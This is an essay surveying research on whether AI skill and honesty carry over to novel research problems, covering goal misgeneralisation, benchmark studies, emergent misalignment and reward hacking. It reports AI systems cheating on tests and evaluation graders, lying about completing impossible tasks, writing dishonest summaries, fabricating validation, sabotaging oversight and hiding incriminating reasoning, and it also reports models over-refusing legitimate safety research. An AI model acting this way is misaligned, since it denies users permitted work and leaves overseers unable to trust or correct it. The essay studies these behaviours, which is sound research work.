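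A further difficulty is that the theorem guarantees the agent will do nearly as well as its mentor, but nobody at the laboratory knows whether the new training method will keep the stronger model honest. Asking for help would still be useful, because an assistant that says "this is unlike anything I have evidence about" avoids giving the false assurance that would do the most harm. Liaw and Plaut study the case with no mentor, in which the agent can abstain and take a safe default action. They prove that the agent can approach the best possible performance by exploring outwards from familiar cases, if rewards don't change abruptly between similar cases and the cases are drawn independently from one distribution. A sequence of research problems probably violates the second condition, because each result influences what researchers ask next.

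All of these guarantees depend on recognising unfamiliar situations, and Plaut's experiments on this are discouraging. The agents were trained on CoinRun, a video game, with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. They learned to run to the right instead of going for the coin. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent competently pursues a goal that coincided with the intended one only in training. When the researchers moved the coin, a good detector should have prompted the agent to ask for help. Some sophisticated detectors, including one that compares several copies of the agent, did no better than asking at random at the start of a level. One of the two best methods asked with a fixed probability at every moment, so the longer an agent took, the more likely it was to have asked. Plaut points out that this works only because running to the wall does no harm in CoinRun.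 If pursuing the wrong goal were harmful, help might come too late.

The failure is informative because the shift was so small. A level with the coin in a different place looks almost the same to a detector as any other level. A research question to which honesty and approval-seeking would give different answers may likewise look ordinary, with familiar vocabulary and format. The detector would have to detect that two goals that used to lead to the same behaviour no longer do, which is harder than detecting strange input.

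Results with language models have been somewhat better. Plaut and colleagues tested 15 models on five sets of multiple-choice questions and recorded the probability each model gave to its chosen answer. In models trained for chat, these probabilities didn't match how often the answers were correct, but correct answers still tended to have higher probabilities, and this tendency was stronger in more capable models. A system could therefore use the probabilities to flag its weaker answers. The questions had known answers, however, so the results show only that models carry some information about their own skill on familiar kinds of question. In another experiment, 12 models worked through 144 tasks with software tools. Telling them to quit when they could not rule out harm, or did not know enough to judge, raised the average safety score by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3 and lowered helpfulness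 by 0.03. The experiment didn't test whether a general reminder about safety would have worked as well.

Conduct is a separate problem, because none of this works unless the assistant reports its uncertainty honestly. Plaut accepts that a misaligned agent would misreport its uncertainty and avoid asking, and so doesn't propose the method as a way to catch such agents. Plaut instead proposes to make asking part of training, so that the agent stays unsure of its true objective and has a reason to seek guidance. The assistant would then learn its caution from examples too, and experiments would have to show whether that caution carries over to questions unlike the examples.

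## Experiments on skill: from familiar to research-level problems

Researchers give the same systems familiar and unfamiliar problems, all with known answers, and compare the scores. These experiments can show how assistants usually perform on unfamiliar problems, whereas learning theory has to allow for the worst case, in which an assistant passes every familiar test and fails at everything else.

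### Accuracy on the line

The best-known result of this kind comes from image recognition. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from simple methods such as nearest neighbours to large neural networks. They tested each model on new images from the population it was trained on, and then on images from a different population. In one experiment, they trained models to classify satellite photographs from 2002 to 2013 and tested them on photographs from 2016 to 2018. Accuracy usually fell after the shift, but by a predictable amount.

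To see the pattern, the researchers converted each accuracy into its probit, which is the point on a standard bell curve with that share of the area to its left. An accuracy of 50 per cent becomes 0, 84 per cent becomes 1 and 98 per cent becomes 2. On this scale, the models lie close to a straight line:

probit(accuracy after the shift) = a + b × probit(accuracy before the shift).

Suppose a is 0 and b is 0.7. A model with 84 per cent accuracy before the shift then has a probit of 0.7 after it, which corresponds to an accuracy of 76 per cent. A model with 98 per cent accuracy before the shift has 92 per cent after it. For a third model with 93 per cent accuracy on the familiar images, the line predicts about 85 per cent on the new ones.

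The line accounted for 98 per cent of the variation between models on the satellite photographs. For models trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs, it accounted for more than 99 per cent on each of four alternative test sets. Training a model for longer or on more images from the same source moved it along the line. Earlier studies had found similar lines for SQuAD, a test of reading comprehension.

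Theory doesn't guarantee such a regular pattern. The bound based on total variation distance allows accuracy after a shift to fall anywhere in a wide band. Miller and colleagues give a simple model that does produce a line. The two classes of input are round clouds of points in d dimensions. The shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by α and their width by γ, and adds a displacement in a random direction. For classifiers that separate the clouds with a flat boundary, the line has slope α/γ, and deviations from it shrink in proportion to 1/√d. In many dimensions, a random displacement is almost at right angles to the direction the classifier relies on, so it does little harm. The slope would be 0.7, for example, if the clouds moved 30 per cent closer together and kept their width.

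This explanation requires the direction of the shift to be independent of the models. If an adversary who knows the models chooses the direction, the line can disappear. Research may break this condition even without an adversary, because a question often stays open when the standard methods fail on it, and those are the methods an assistant has learned from the literature.

Under some ordinary shifts, too, accuracy before the shift is a poor guide to accuracy after it. When models that detect tumours in tissue samples were tested on samples from a new hospital, those with 95 per cent accuracy before the shift scored anywhere from about 50 per cent, no better than guessing, to 95 per cent. The correlation can even turn negative. In an experiment in *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024), the colour of a handwritten digit gave a slight clue to its label in training and a weaker one afterwards.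 When the training data also contained many wrong labels, the models that did better before the shift did worse after it. On satellite photographs with wrong labels, the usual positive correlation returned if training stopped before the models had memorised those labels. *ODP-Bench* (2025) also attributes failures to misleading clues, as existing methods for predicting accuracy after a shift failed on data in which such clues were strong.

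Even a perfect line requires scores from after the shift to draw. A laboratory could test its older assistants on research problems that people have since solved and use the line to predict how a new assistant will do on problems of that kind, but it can't do this for a kind of problem that nobody has solved yet.

### From easy problems to hard ones

With language models, researchers have asked whether training on easy problems improves performance on hard ones. This matters for supervision, because people can label easy problems correctly and often can't label hard ones. (Weak-to-strong training, in which a weaker model supplies the labels for a stronger one, addresses the same difficulty.)

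Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, tested models on hard questions in three conditions: with no worked examples, with easy examples, and with hard examples. They then calculated

supervision gap recovered = (easy − none) / (hard − none),

where each term is the accuracy on the hard questions. If a model scores 50 per cent with no examples, 58 per cent with easy ones and 60 per cent with hard ones, the easy examples have recovered 80 per cent of the gap. For Llama 2, a model with 70 billion parameters, the figure was usually between 70 and 100 per cent. This held for several ways of measuring difficulty, including school grade and the number of reasoning steps. The benefit shrank when the examples were much easier than the test. On college science questions, eighth-grade examples recovered 74 per cent of the gap and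 third-grade examples 57 per cent.

In many of these experiments, the model saw only ten examples, too few to teach it college physics. Hase and colleagues conclude that the examples draw out knowledge the model already has from its initial training on text. That is good news for supervision, but it helps less with an unsolved problem, where the model may have no such knowledge. They warn that their results may not extend to unsolved scientific questions. A high recovery figure can also go with a low score. A model that gets 30 per cent of hard questions right after either kind of example has recovered the whole gap but still gets most of the questions wrong. Accuracy fell as the questions got harder on every measure they used.

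Later work found less carry-over. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, let models rather than people determine which questions are hard. They used the Rasch model from educational testing, which gives each test-taker an ability θ and each question a difficulty β, and sets

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ−β)).

Researchers used the published results of more than 4,000 models on each of six benchmarks to estimate the difficulty of every question. On their scale, a model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50 per cent chance of answering it correctly, and one more unit of ability raises that chance to 73 per cent. They sorted the questions into ten groups by difficulty and trained seven models on one group at a time. Training helped most on groups close in difficulty to the training group. When the difference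 in difficulty was large, training sometimes made a model worse.

The two studies disagree partly because they define difficulty differently. Kordi and colleagues found that questions that are easy for people are often not easy for models. On one set of mathematics problems, the number of solution steps was almost unrelated to how hard models found the problem. Training data that people call easy may therefore include much that is hard for a model, which would make the jump to hard questions smaller than it looks. The training methods also differed. Kordi and colleagues adjusted all of a model's parameters on a narrow band of questions, which may have damaged skills that ten examples in a prompt would not have damaged. Their largest model had 14 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for the best current systems. But the mismatch between human and model difficulty is a problem for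 anyone who trusts an assistant with a new question because it seems only slightly harder than the last one.

Much of the work from 2026 uses reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for solving problems. Some of it supports Hase and colleagues. In *Language-based Trial and Error Falls Behind in the Era of Experience* (2026), models that practised on Rubik's Cubes scrambled with up to three turns could also solve cubes scrambled with four or five. *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026) reports that training with a small amount of labelled easy data raised one model's mathematics results by 12.1 per cent, with some benefit in biology, chemistry and physics.

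In reinforcement learning, a model earns no reward on a hard problem it never solves, so it has nothing to learn from. According to *POPE* (2026), adding easy problems to the training mix speeds up learning on the easy problems but often stalls or worsens it on the hard ones. In *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026), models that learned mathematics from a teacher model generally did worse when trained on only very easy or only very hard problems than when trained on a varied mix.

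*Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) reports the result that bears most directly on novelty. Models trained on simple instances of a task improved on more complex instances under nearly every training method, but when the same procedure appeared in a different form, the improvement was close to zero or negative. Skill therefore seems to carry over better to harder problems than to problems set out differently. Research problems are often both harder and different in form. A longer proof of a familiar type is mostly harder, while a problem that nobody has yet put into mathematical terms is also different in form.

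### Olympiad questions and research questions

These experiments used school and college questions, or puzzles. *FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from OpenAI, comes closer to research. It tested leading models on 100 short-answer questions in the style of the international science olympiads and 60 sub-problems from scientific research. Former olympiad medallists and team coaches wrote the olympiad questions. Scientists wrote the research questions about their own specialities and intended each to take at least three to five hours. GPT-5.2, the best model overall, scored 77 per cent on the olympiad set and 25 per cent on the research set. These scores are from January 2026, and OpenAI has released several stronger models since.

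The writers produced original questions for both sets, so newness alone can't explain the 52-point gap. The research questions are longer and more specialised, so much of the gap may be due to difficulty. Similarly, *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples* (2022) finds that a major reason for lower accuracy after a shift is that the new test sets contain a larger share of confusing images.

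Grading also matters, because an olympiad answer is right if it matches the reference answer, while a research answer earns up to ten points for separate steps and needs seven to pass. A model with an independent 55 per cent chance of earning each of ten points would pass only 27 per cent of the questions. Real points are not independent, but the example shows that a pass rate of 25 per cent is compatible with a lot of correct work. Some points also depend on specific facts. For example, one chemistry question about changes to the nitrogen atoms in a dye molecule gives a point for describing the particular reaction chemists used to make those changes.

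The writers also rejected or changed questions that OpenAI's internal models answered well, which lowers the scores of OpenAI's models in particular. GPT-5 marked the answers, although its marks did not differ meaningfully from human ones. No people took the test, so nobody knows how a good physicist from a neighbouring speciality would have scored.

Other benchmarks have had large grading problems. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists check six physics benchmarks, not including FrontierScience. Of 308 apparent errors by the model GPT-5.6 Sol, only 19 were the model's own. The rest came from wrong reference answers, unclear questions or graders that rejected correct answers. One grader gave no credit for P/(3√6), although it equals the reference answer, √6P/18. On CritPt, a set of research-level physics questions, the model's published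 score was 32 per cent. After the physicists worked out their own reference answers and repaired or removed faulty questions, the model scored 87.5 per cent on the 54 that remained.

The two CritPt scores cover different sets of questions, so they are not strictly comparable. Even so, low scores on research-style questions are weak evidence of low skill until experts have checked the marking. Some of the model's remaining errors come from using a familiar result where it doesn't apply. In one problem, a projectile explodes in flight, and in all four attempts the model applied a rule about the centre of mass to the places where the fragments land. The rule describes the fragments at a single moment, but they can land at different times.

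In all six benchmarks, an expert has already put each problem into a form that has a definite answer. Ansari and colleagues also set agents to work on several open problems in theoretical physics. As of September 2026, the agents had not fully solved any of them and had made much less progress than similar agents had on open problems in mathematics.

### Whole research projects

*FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke et al., 2026) tests agents on projects instead of questions. Forty-two physicists turned their own research into 56 tasks, and they report that the original projects took about 270 days on average. The agent receives a short brief like one a supervisor might give a new student. It has up to ten hours to read the literature, choose a method, do the work, and submit numerical results and a paper. It passes only if the numbers satisfy an automatic check and the paper meets every requirement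 the physicist marked as essential.

In one task, the agent has to find the laser frequency at which a long row of strontium atoms changes from a disordered state to an ordered one. It can take measurements on a simulated apparatus that holds at most three atoms, so it must use those measurements to build a model, simulate longer rows, and extrapolate. GPT-6 Astra failed all three of its attempts. It skipped the calibration of the apparatus, took more measurements than a real experiment could, and misunderstood how the ends of a finite row affect the result. The reviewers also found faults in the task's grading.

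The researchers tested 22 models with three attempts at each task, or 168 attempts per model. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, passing 46 attempts, or 27 per cent. Its numbers were right in 77 attempts, but 31 of those failed an essential scientific requirement. The earlier Claude Opus 5 passed only 9.5 per cent, so scores are rising quickly.

GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 87.5 per cent on the corrected CritPt questions, passed 7 per cent of these attempts. Kimi K3, an open model, scored 67 per cent on the same questions and passed 2 per cent of the attempts. The model that did better on the short questions also did better on the projects, which fits the idea that skill on one predicts skill on the other. But nobody could have worked out the project scores from the CritPt scores alone. A project also has many more steps that can go wrong than a question does, so scores would fall a lot even if every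 step were familiar.

Physicists then read all 168 attempts by GPT-6 Astra and labelled what went wrong, allowing several labels per attempt. Of the 143 recorded failures, 48 per cent involved a lack of rigour, 34 per cent a lack of expert intuition, and 27 per cent poor use of the literature. Mistakes in the physics itself were less common. The typical failure of rigour was a circular check, in which the agent tested its result with a method that relied on the same wrong assumption as the result. In a task on the large-scale distribution of galaxies, the agents' program was supposed to measure the size of a pattern left by sound waves in the early universe, but it returned a precise size even for data without the pattern.

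More reading in each field might have been enough to help the agents if they had mainly lacked knowledge, but a habit of circular checking can cause errors in any field. It is most harmful when nobody has an independent answer to compare with. The laboratory's assistant could make the same mistake by testing its prediction about the stronger model with an argument that assumes strong models behave like weak ones. Better training might break the habit, because circular checks also occur on problems with known answers, where a grader can penalise them.

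The labels are judgements, however, and "expert intuition" may partly be knowledge that experts never write down, which would blur the line between the two. The labels also cover only one model, and the best-scoring model may fail in other ways. The reviewers concluded that nine of the 168 attempts had failed unfairly, and correcting this would raise GPT-6 Astra's pass rate from 15 to 20 per cent. Results also depend on the grader. In the first round of testing, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 37 attempts when GPT-5.6 Sol graded them and 44 when it graded its own work.

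Most of these were failures of skill. The reviewers marked two attempts for fabrication and none for trying to cheat the grading. Some cases are harder to classify. In a task on how polymers scatter radiation, the agents kept a wrong sign in a formula and adjusted other quantities to compensate. They claimed in their papers that the result had been validated, but recorded the unsolved problem in an appendix.

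### From an average to a single question

Claude Opus 5.5's average pass rate on FrontierPhysics was 27 per cent, but its successes were concentrated in certain tasks. In three attempts at each task, it passed 45 per cent of the tasks at least once and failed the other 31 tasks every time. If it had had the same 27 per cent chance on every task, it would have passed about 62 per cent of them at least once. Someone with a new project would need to know which group of tasks the project resembles.

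The choice of tasks also affects the average. The benchmark needs reference answers, so the physicists submitted projects they had already finished. This excludes problems that nobody has managed to solve and problems where people still disagree about what would count as an answer.

Experiments like these can show how skill tends to change across a constructed shift, and whether newer models handle it better. They can't give the error rate for the laboratory's question about honesty, because that rate depends on which tasks the question is grouped with. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the chance of a wrong answer would be about one in eight if the question were like a well-posed physics problem, while the chance of failure would be about thirteen in fourteen if it were like a whole research project. More testing would make both figures more precise, but the laboratory would still have to judge which one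 applies.

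## Experiments on conduct: do honesty and intended goals carry over?

An assistant that lacks the skill for a new problem often fails visibly. The code crashes, the proof has a gap, or a physicist spots a circular check. If the assistant keeps its skill but stops pursuing what its users want, it produces competent work with the wrong aim, and a reader who can't judge the answer independently may not notice. Researchers therefore study conduct separately from skill. They train a system to behave well in one setting, move it to another where it is just as capable, and see whether it still does what they intended.

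### Goal misgeneralisation in CoinRun

The first experiments of this kind used simple video games. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents to play CoinRun, which Plaut also used. In this game, a character has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent earned 10 points for collecting the coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. The levels were randomly generated, so the agent couldn't rely on a memorised series of moves, and it learned to run and dodge well in general.

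When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still dodged the enemies but generally ran on to the end of the level. Getting the coin and going right had earned the same reward in every training level, so the reward did not favor either goal, and going right was apparently easier to learn.

An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it sometimes, so the raw success rate is misleading. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of the test levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent. The small difference could simply mean that the trained agent was better at staying alive. Without the baseline figure, a tester might conclude that the trained agent was pursuing the coin but often failed to reach it.

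Langosco and colleagues also give a formal definition, which separates this failure from incompetence. Let τ be the sequence of moves that the system makes. One explanation of τ is that the system is an agent pursuing some reward R. The other is that it is a mere device, following some rule d that does not aim at anything. The two explanations give τ the probabilities

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R), summed over possible rewards R,

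p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d), summed over possible devices d,

where η is how plausible each reward or device was beforehand. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the system earns a low reward in the new setting and p_agent(τ) is, on average, greater than p_device(τ). In other words, its behaviour makes more sense as the pursuit of some goal than as aimless movement, but the goal is the wrong one. An agent that fell into the first pit would also earn a low reward, but that would be a failure of skill.

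The failure requires training varied enough to produce robust skill, and a proxy, meaning another goal that correlates with the intended one in training but not later. Langosco and colleagues think both conditions are common in real problems. CoinRun's levels varied a great deal, which made the agent skilful, but the coin's position never varied, so the training didn't correct the agent's goal. When just 2 per cent of the training levels had the coin in a random place, the agent went for the coin much more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level could then find it anywhere in the level.

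A little variety in training is not always enough. In another game, a mouse learned to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze, and it went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. The researchers retrained it with the cheese placed in a gradually larger region around the corner. The mouse kept relying on location until the region was quite large, even though location was no longer reliable.

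Sometimes the training data do not settle which goal is correct. One agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line and, when later given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. This is a mistake only if the designers cared about shape rather than colour, and the training did not indicate which they meant. In another game, the agent earned points for opening chests with keys, which were scarce in training. When the researchers made keys plentiful, the agent collected all of them before it opened the remaining chests, although the spare keys were worthless. It had learned to treat collecting keys as a goal in itself, much like the factory manager in Barnett and Gillen's example, who also valued a means as an end.

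For a research assistant, the coin might be a true answer and the wall might be a report that reviewers approve of. Developers could apply the CoinRun remedy by including some training cases in which reviewers approved of a wrong answer, such as old papers that satisfied their reviewers and later turned out to be wrong. But the game-playing networks, like Plaut's coffee-making robot, started with no knowledge of what anyone might want, whereas a language model already has a concept of honesty that training may only need to select.

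### Testing honesty on questions that stand in for unanswerable ones

Paul Christiano proposed a way to test whether honesty generalises in language models. In his proposed experiment, a model has learned English and French from text, but its supervisors know only English. They can use a textbook and a dictionary to check its answers about French grammar and word meanings, but they cannot check its answers about tone. They train it to answer questions about grammar and meaning correctly, then ask it whether a French sentence sounds angry or sad. Bilingual people who take no part in the training grade its answers about tone.

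The model must already have information about tone, because it uses tone to predict the next words of a French text. A wrong answer would therefore suggest that its answers do not reflect that information. Christiano expected that training on two kinds of question would not be enough, and suggested also rewarding answers about tone that seem plausible to someone who knows no French. The model could then score well by giving either true answers or answers that only sound plausible, and the experiment would show which it had learned. He gave a strong positive result about a 50% chance. He also saw a weakness in the analogy, because text written by people contains many honest answers about French but none about matters that no human understands.

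*Generalization Analogies (GENIES)* (Clymer, Baker and colleagues, 2023) reports similar experiments on reward models, which score other models' responses during training and so influence what those models learn to do. A reward model had to pick which of two responses followed an instruction better. Clymer and colleagues trained it on one set of examples and tested it on another, using 69 pairs of training and test sets.

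In most of the 69 shifts, the test task differed greatly from the training task. The reward model might train on Python programming and then judge answers about American history, or train on easy puzzles and then judge hard ones. Other shifts tested for a likely bad habit by using cases where the habit would lead to a different choice than following the instruction.

To separate failures of generalisation from a lack of ability, the researchers calculated

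elicitation = S / T,

where S is the accuracy on the new examples after training only on the old ones, and T is an estimate of the best accuracy the model could reach, based on training with examples of the new kind. A reward model that scored 72 per cent when it could have scored 90 would have an elicitation of 80 per cent. The figures look more impressive than they are, because guessing between two responses already gives an accuracy of 50 per cent.

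A reward model built on LLaMA-30B did well on the large shifts. After training on Python problems, it reached 87 per cent elicitation on American history. Training on ordinary Python gave 96 per cent on an altered version of Python whose rules it had rarely or never seen, and training on easy visual puzzles gave 75 per cent on much harder ones. These results alone might suggest that the model had learned to recognise when a response follows an instruction.

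The results on the traps were different. In a simplified version of one, the instruction is to name an animal that barks and not to use capital letters, although the responder would receive $100 for using them. The reward models often preferred the answer in capitals. They also favoured accurate answers when the instruction explicitly asked for inaccurate ones, and answers that repeated common human misconceptions. Clymer and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to favour a kind of character common in internet text, one that is agreeable and helpful but also motivated by money.

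One comparison supports this. Before this training, LLaMA-30B could already rank two responses by how probable each was as text. On the new examples, the trained reward model agreed with this ranking 70 per cent of the time, but chose the response that followed the instruction only 66 per cent of the time. Larger models did better on the large shifts, but on average no better on the traps. The models dated from 2023 and had at most 30 billion parameters, so the trend may not hold for current ones.

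The researchers then tried other methods on 15 shifts where ordinary training had generalised badly. Ordinary fine-tuning was 94 per cent accurate on examples like those it had trained on, and a method that reads a direction from the model's internal activity was 86 per cent accurate. But on the 15 shifts, fine-tuning improved on the untrained ranking by only 4 percentage points of elicitation, compared with 12 for the other method, out of a possible 48 or so. A developer who compared the two in the usual way, on examples like the training data, would have picked the one that generalised worse. Even the better method was close to guessing, or worse, on six of the 15 shifts.

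Clymer and colleagues compare these shifts to the wind tunnels and pressure chambers used to test aircraft parts before flight. Nobody can measure whether a reward model judges correctly where people can't tell which response is right, but researchers can measure whether a training method controls generalisation across many other shifts, such as from school to university mathematics. If it does, they have some reason to expect it to work on the shift they can't measure. The laboratory with the question about a stronger model could train an assistant to be honest about small models, then test its honesty about somewhat larger ones it has never seen.

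Such a test is better at ruling methods out than at showing that they are safe. A method that fails on a measurable jump is a poor choice for an unmeasurable one, but a method that succeeds may have relied on something the measurable jumps have in common. Clymer and colleagues point out that models could do well on all their tasks by imitating human judgement, which is unreliable on questions that humans can't judge. They also note that a reward model must be reliable in the worst case as well as on average, because a model trained against it may learn to exploit its errors.

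### Emergent misalignment

The experiments so far tested whether good conduct spreads beyond the cases in training. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that bad conduct can spread far beyond them. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, answered with code that contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. This effect, in which training on narrow bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general, is called emergent misalignment.

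*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a control experiment in which the researchers presented nearly the same flawed code as teaching material for a security course. The broad misalignment then largely disappeared, so it had come from what the code implied about its writer's intentions rather than from the code itself.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, extended the finding to other subjects. They fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o, each on 6,000 pieces of bad advice in one area, such as health, law, personal finance or car maintenance, and then asked each copy 44 unrelated questions. When asked for ten ways to make money quickly, a model trained only on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money. Training on good advice had no such effect.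 Subtly wrong advice did slightly more harm on average than obviously wrong advice, which is worrying for research, where errors in training data are likely to be subtle.

The effect also appeared when the model was given no examples of bad advice. Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward the reasoning model o3-mini for answers that a grader marked as inaccurate. The model received only a score as feedback, but it became broadly misaligned, and in its written reasoning it sometimes described itself as another character, such as a "bad boy". The researchers infer that the model already contained something like this character and that training brought it out.

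Evidence from inside the models supports this. As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations, and some directions in the space of activations correspond to recognisable concepts. Wang and colleagues found one direction, representing a "toxic persona", that was active in every misaligned model they examined. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned models made them behave better. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* found a small set of such directions shared by four unrelated kinds of bad training. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, and adding them to a model with no bad training raised the rate to as much as 45.4 per cent. Such rates depend heavily on which questions the experimenters ask, so they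 are more useful for comparing models within an experiment than for predicting behaviour in use.

Barnett and Gillen base their argument on the many goals that would fit the same training data. In these experiments, training seems instead to select from a much smaller set of characters that the model has already learned from text, and the selected character's conduct carries over to subjects that the training never covered. If bad character generalises this easily, good character may too. In one of Wang and colleagues' experiments, training on 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment that training on insecure code had caused. But a flaw in training that had nothing to do with research can also make a model behave worse in research.

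The repairs may be less complete than they look. According to *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), Dubiński and colleagues trained models that misbehave only when certain words or contexts are present. They then tried several remedies, such as mixing in good data or fine-tuning on harmless examples afterwards. The models passed general tests but still misbehaved on prompts that resembled the original bad training. An assistant that picked up bad habits on research tasks might therefore pass a general test of character and still misbehave in research.

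Most of these experiments use artificial data. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents for the sources of the persona directions and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers generated from the same content did. Wang and colleagues' result is the closest to a research assistant's training. They studied models that had learned to cheat on real coding tasks. The models did not become malicious in general, but they became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, the faults that matter most in an assistant whose work nobody can fully check.

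### Training that improved conduct

Laboratories have also improved their models' conduct. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike recalls that early models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning behaved badly. Claude Sonnet 3.7 tended to cheat on test cases, and OpenAI's o3 often lied. Between May and November 2025, Anthropic's models improved greatly in automated audits, even as the company continued to scale up reinforcement learning. As in the audits that Chen and colleagues ran, researchers supply the scenarios, such as a dark-web shopping assistant or an imminent shutdown. OpenAI's and Google's models improved over roughly the same period, so the progress did not depend on one company's methods.

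OpenAI has tested more directly whether such training carries over. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how well the model resists jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past its safety training. In one set, half the prompts came from an attacking model that had supplied none of the training data. In another test, the attackers were quite different from those used in training and could adapt over several turns. GPT-6 Astra resisted both better than earlier models. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside OpenAI, it also received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The best of Chen and colleagues' training methods likewise carried over to unseen benchmarks.

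A study of hidden objectives suggests that training a model on some of a character's traits may also give it the others. Researchers fine-tuned a model on documents that described an imaginary kind of AI system that flatters its reward model, and listed this system's habits. They then trained the model to show some of the habits, and it picked up the rest without further training. The Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger describes this result in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025) and suggests using the same technique to produce good conduct. Developers would teach a model about a character with all the virtues they want, then train it on the virtues that are easiest to check. Training a model to be honest about small experiments might then also make it honest about questions that nobody can check. However, the study produced a bad character, and the researchers knew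 which habits to look for.

Caution can also generalize too broadly, though the resulting refusals are at least easy to notice. Claude Opus 4.6 refused to help with 88 per cent of simulated AI safety research tasks, and The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.7 still refused 33 per cent. The tasks were legitimate, but safety research often involves studying deception or sabotage, and a model trained to avoid these behaviors may fail to distinguish studying them from engaging in them.

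All these tests involve misconduct that a judge can recognise. A few days after publishing its card, OpenAI added a caution that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. The card also reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, so the remaining failures may be harder to see.

### Conduct on impossible tasks

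An impossible task is one of the closest measurable substitutes for a research problem that an assistant can't solve. In both cases, the honest report is "I could not do this", but the assistant may be able to hand in something that looks like success.

Anthropic gives its models coding problems that have no honest solution and counts how often they cheat the tests, first without and then with an instruction not to cheat. All Things How, a technology site, reports the results for Claude Opus 4.7, and *Reward Hacking*, a summary of another Anthropic system card, reports them for Claude Mythos Preview.

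| Model | Cheated without the instruction | Cheated despite the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45% | 37.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45% | 12.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20% |

Opus 4.7 was no more honest than its predecessor by default, but it responded much better when told what the user wanted. This suggests that much of its cheating comes from misjudging what counts as success, rather than from a fixed aim of passing tests by any means. Clear instructions can therefore help a laboratory, but they don't always work. In a similar test with impossible tasks on a computer screen, Opus 4.6 cheated in 24 per cent of cases without the instruction and 31.6 per cent with it.

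Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, gave several OpenAI models an impossible programming task. In the system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI reports that the model lied about completing the task in 29 per cent of samples, compared with 7 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 10 per cent for GPT-5.3 Codex. GPT-5.5 did nothing deceptive on all of Apollo's other tests of covert action, so Apollo would have found no deception in these tests without the impossible task.

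METR (2026), an independent evaluator, also found problems with the next model, GPT-5.6 Sol. When METR tried to measure how long a software task the model could complete, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested in the same way. The estimate of the model's skill depended heavily on how METR counted the cheating. Conduct and skill are distinct, but an assistant's dishonesty can make both hard to measure.

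Some later results are much better. Digital Applied (2026) describes a test in which Claude models summarise a coding session with failing tests and missing features. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a dishonest summary 65.2 per cent of the time. The rate was 3.7 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8, 4.6 per cent for Claude Fable 5 and 6 per cent for Claude Mythos 5. Mythos 5 was also more likely to present a real bug as a design decision than to report it. In research, this kind of evasion would be harder to catch than an invented result, because reports normally include design decisions.

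The fall from 65 to about 4 per cent shows that developers can correct this kind of dishonesty once they can measure it. It is less clear whether the correction extends to hard problems outside the test. Most frontier research questions are neither routine nor known to be impossible, and the assistant may be unsure whether it has succeeded. An assistant that has learned to admit that a test failed still needs to learn to admit that an argument is weak when no test shows the weakness.

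### Is present good conduct evidence about future conduct?

Leike finds the record encouraging. He had been nervous enough about the models of early 2025 to write an internal memo about them, which he says "didn't age well". He thinks developers need a model that is about as good as human researchers at alignment research and that they can trust more than themselves to do it. They would not need to align a superintelligence directly. People could read and understand such a model's work because it would be in their own field.

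Hubinger, who works at the same company, also thinks that current models are mostly well aligned, but he is less hopeful. He argues that developers have so far faced only the easy version of the problem, because people can still read what a model did and decide whether it was acceptable. The misaligned characters that have appeared in training were also easy to catch, because their bad intentions showed in their written reasoning and in staged scenarios. He thinks good behaviour will carry over to situations that nobody can check only if the model behaves well "for the right reasons", and the present record doesn't show what models' actual reasons are.

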